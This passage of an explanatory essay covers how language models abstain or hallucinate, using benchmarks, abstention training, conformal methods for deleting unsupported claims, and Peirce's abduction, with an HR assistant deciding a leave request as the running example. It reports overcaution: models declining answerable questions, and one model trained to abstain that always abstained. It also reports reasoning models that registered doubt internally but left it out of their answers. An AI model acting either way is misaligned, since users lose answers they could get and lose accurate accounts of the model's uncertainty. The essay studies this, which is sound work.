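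Other wording also affects how often models abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant made a Gemma model abstain 31.9 points less often when the evidence was neutral. When a user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often, perhaps because the user was asking it to confirm something it couldn't. If the assistant declines to say whether Dana gets leave, the phrasing of the request may have influenced that more than the missing start date did.

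### Have benchmarks and training changed?

Some benchmarks penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three models scored above zero at its launch. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, the company then added the test to its main ranking of models and dropped three older ones. One of these, MMLU-Pro, gave no credit for "I don't know".

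AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%.

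By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reduced the rate to 4.2%, according to Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives its overall score as 54. If version 1.1 of the test defines both measures as before, the model answered about 56% of the questions correctly and about 2% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Its accuracy is close to GPT-5.5's, with far fewer wrong answers, though the two models took different versions of the test. This shows that a model can answer many questions correctly and decline most of the others instead of guessing. It doesn't show whether the new scoring led Google to train the model that way.

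Researchers have also tried rewarding abstention during training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model matched or beat some much larger models without this training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to write the exact words "I don't know", which a program can detect without using another model as a judge.

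Teaching a model to respond to any threshold has proved harder. Moon trained one on two thresholds, and it didn't consistently follow others. A version trained on four answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that had been specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often departed from the rule it had learned. Moon also cites work in which a model trained with an option to abstain learned to always abstain.

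### Wrong answers avoided and right answers lost

The cost of caution is easiest to see when the same model answers the same questions with and without it. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the model abstained. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right: normally | Right: with the check | Wrong: normally | Wrong: with the check |
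|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every model, the check prevented more wrong answers than right ones. The ratio was worst for Gemini, which lost 10 right answers per 100 questions while avoiding 19 wrong ones. Even for Gemini, the check was worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. All four models did worse with the check when measured by accuracy alone.

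Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions without a definite answer. In one question, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight, the same kind of gap as Dana's missing start date. The benchmark also counts caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions, so its results cover labelling a claim and asking for missing information as well as declining to answer.

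The models in AbstentionBench often answered when they should have abstained, but seldom made the opposite mistake. Larger models were hardly any better. In two pairs of models, extra training in reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, and some reasoning models gave definite answers even though their reasoning included expressions of doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally registered that a problem had no solution but left this out of their answers. Developers have since replaced all the models in AbstentionBench, and the judge that detected abstentions was right only 88% of the time.

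A newer test shows that a model can abstain often without judging well when to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong one in its place. With the right answer available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, and the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of the questions. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The cautious models were mostly cautious whether or not the right answer was available, so they would have withheld any right answers they could have given.

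### Deleting claims with a stated guarantee

A draft may contain ten good sentences and one bad one, and declining the whole question would lose all of them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to delete individual claims that comes with a stated probability that everything left is supported. It needs no access to the inside of the model:

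1. Collect some past answers, split them into claims, and give each claim a score for how reliable it seems.
2. Have people label each claim as supported or unsupported.
3. For each answer, write down the highest score that an unsupported claim received. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would have cleaned up the answer.
4. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest. With n answers and a tolerated failure rate of α, the cutoff is number k in the list, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
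5. In new answers, delete every claim that doesn't score above the cutoff.

Suppose the personnel department labels nine answers and gets these numbers in step 3, with 0 for an answer that had no unsupported claims:

0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.66, 0.90.

If it accepts one failure in five, then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the cutoff is the eighth number, 0.66. If it accepts only one in ten, k is 9 and the cutoff is 0.90. A new answer about Dana might then come out like this:

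| Claim | Score | One failure in five | One failure in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees with a year's service get parental leave | 0.88 | Keep | Delete |
| Dana is an employee | 0.81 | Keep | Delete |
| Dana gets parental leave | 0.58 | Delete | Delete |
| The leave is fully paid | 0.35 | Delete | Delete |

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new question comes from the same source as the nine old ones. We don't know the highest score of an unsupported claim in the new answer, but if we added it to the list, it would be equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case it is below the 0.66 cutoff, and deletion removes every unsupported claim.

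This works even if the scores are poor, but the method then deletes more good claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's best practical score came from asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how often each claim reappeared. An assistant that always assumes a year's service would give "Dana gets parental leave" a very high score. If the labelled answers contain many such mistakes, the cutoff rises until the method deletes almost every claim.

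The method did fairly well with 50 labelled examples from each of three sets of questions. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies contained no unsupported claims, and deleting around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. For mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably need fewer deletions.

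### What the guarantee leaves out

What counts as "supported" depends on how the people labelling the claims interpret the word. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google, so a correct start date from Dana's public profile could have counted as supported. A personnel department would have to label claims against its own records. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in some versions an entailment model can do the labelling, and the guarantee then covers only what that model classifies as supported.

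The stated probability is also an average over similar questions, so it guarantees nothing about Dana's question in particular. Suppose four in five questions are about parking and the assistant always handles them correctly, while every answer about leave contains an unsupported claim. The system would meet its 80% target and fail everyone who asked about leave. And if the company rewrites its leave policy, the old labelled answers may no longer resemble the new ones. Moon saw a similar problem with a cutoff for declining questions. The cutoff was set on one collection of trivia questions and applied to another, where it did worse at t = 0.75 than telling the models that they could abstain.

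A strict cutoff can delete every claim in an answer, as in the last column of the table about Dana. Promising a failure rate of 5% takes at least 19 labelled answers, and the department has only nine, so it can make that promise only by deleting everything. An empty answer still counts as a success because it contains nothing unsupported, so anyone who reports the guarantee should also report how many claims were kept. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes that number as the measure of an answer's quality.

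Researchers have since tried to fix these weaknesses. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues whose guarantees hold for separate groups of prompts. This would help with the parking example if the company put questions about leave in their own group. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the cutoff vary with the prompt. However, it aims to produce a set of answers that includes at least one correct answer, so Dana would still have to work out which answer was correct.

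*IntroConformal* (2026), which checks claims about images, limits the expected share of unsupported claims rather than the chance that an answer contains any. This looser target suits long answers, where one unsupported claim in thirty might not justify deleting much of the answer. But it offers less protection when that one claim decides whether Dana gets leave.

Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. If the method deletes "Dana has a year's service" but keeps "so Dana gets parental leave", the reader sees the conclusion without its weak premise, which is worse than seeing both. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) explains a stricter standard called coherent factuality, under which earlier statements must support each remaining step. This resembles the requirement that a set of beliefs be founded. Applying it requires a map of how the claims depend on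 each other, which may not be available.

The sentences left after deletion may also read badly. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that having a model rewrite them to read smoothly can introduce new fabrications. It proposes generating answers from a calibrated distribution instead, so that nothing has to be deleted afterwards.

### Hypotheses that nothing yet supports

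The main objection to withholding is that people often need claims before they have evidence for them. Suppose payroll rejects Dana's leave request without giving a reason. Dana may have worked there for less than a year, the file may belong to another employee named Dana, or a form may be missing. The records don't favour any of these explanations, but a system that deleted all three would have nothing to investigate.

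The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called forming such hypotheses abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact C, realises that C would be expected if A were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect A. Peirce thought that this was the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas, since deduction only works out what a hypothesis implies and induction only tests it.

Some definitions of hallucination seem to forbid new ideas. *Innovation* (2026) describes Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 mathematical framework, in which a statement counts as a fact only if it could appear in the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a true discovery.

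With support defined as raised probability, the conflict is smaller than it looks. If A implies C, then by Bayes' theorem

P(A | C) = P(A) / P(C),

which is greater than P(A) whenever C was uncertain and A was possible. The surprising fact therefore supports any hypothesis that implies it, but it supports them all by the same factor and gives no reason to prefer one to another. If each of the three explanations would have made payroll reject Dana's request, the rejection makes each more probable, though none may become probable enough to assert.

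A filter strict enough to delete the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's false claim about a planet called Vulcan might well have deleted his correct claim about Neptune too, because he reached both by the same reasoning. In 1846 he explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the irregularity.

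The usual reply is that entertaining a claim differs from asserting it. Le Verrier could calculate where a planet would be without telling anyone that it was there. The assistant can likewise write "Dana may lack a year's service", which is correct because the records don't rule it out, and then check the file. A program that removes unsupported assertions from the final answer can leave hypotheses in the reasoning, provided it keeps the word "may" when it splits the text into claims.

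The reply works well when the hypothesis only leads to a test. Peirce recommended trying a hypothesis early if it is easy to test, even if it is unlikely to be true. Opening Dana's file takes a minute, so the hypothesis doesn't need to meet a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75 first.

It also works for some actions that rely on a hypothesis. The earlier figures gave a probability of 0.14 that Dana gets leave and has arranged to start it in March. Suppose a manager would spend one hour booking temporary cover but lose ten hours if short-staffed. Without a booking, the expected loss is 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 hours, which is more than the hour spent booking. Booking is therefore sensible, although "Dana will be on leave from March" is probably false and nobody should assert it.

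But the distinction gives much less protection when the action has the same effect as the assertion. If the assistant approves Dana's leave in the personnel system without ever writing "Dana has a year's service", Dana will still turn down other arrangements. A rule that covers only sentences would allow this, so the threshold has to apply to the approval itself and should depend on how much harm a mistaken approval would do.

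A hypothesis can also turn into an assertion when someone records it without its uncertainty. If the manager's booking is labelled "cover for Dana's parental leave", an assistant that reads it next week may treat the leave as settled. "Provisional cover, in case Dana qualifies" would be just as quick to write.
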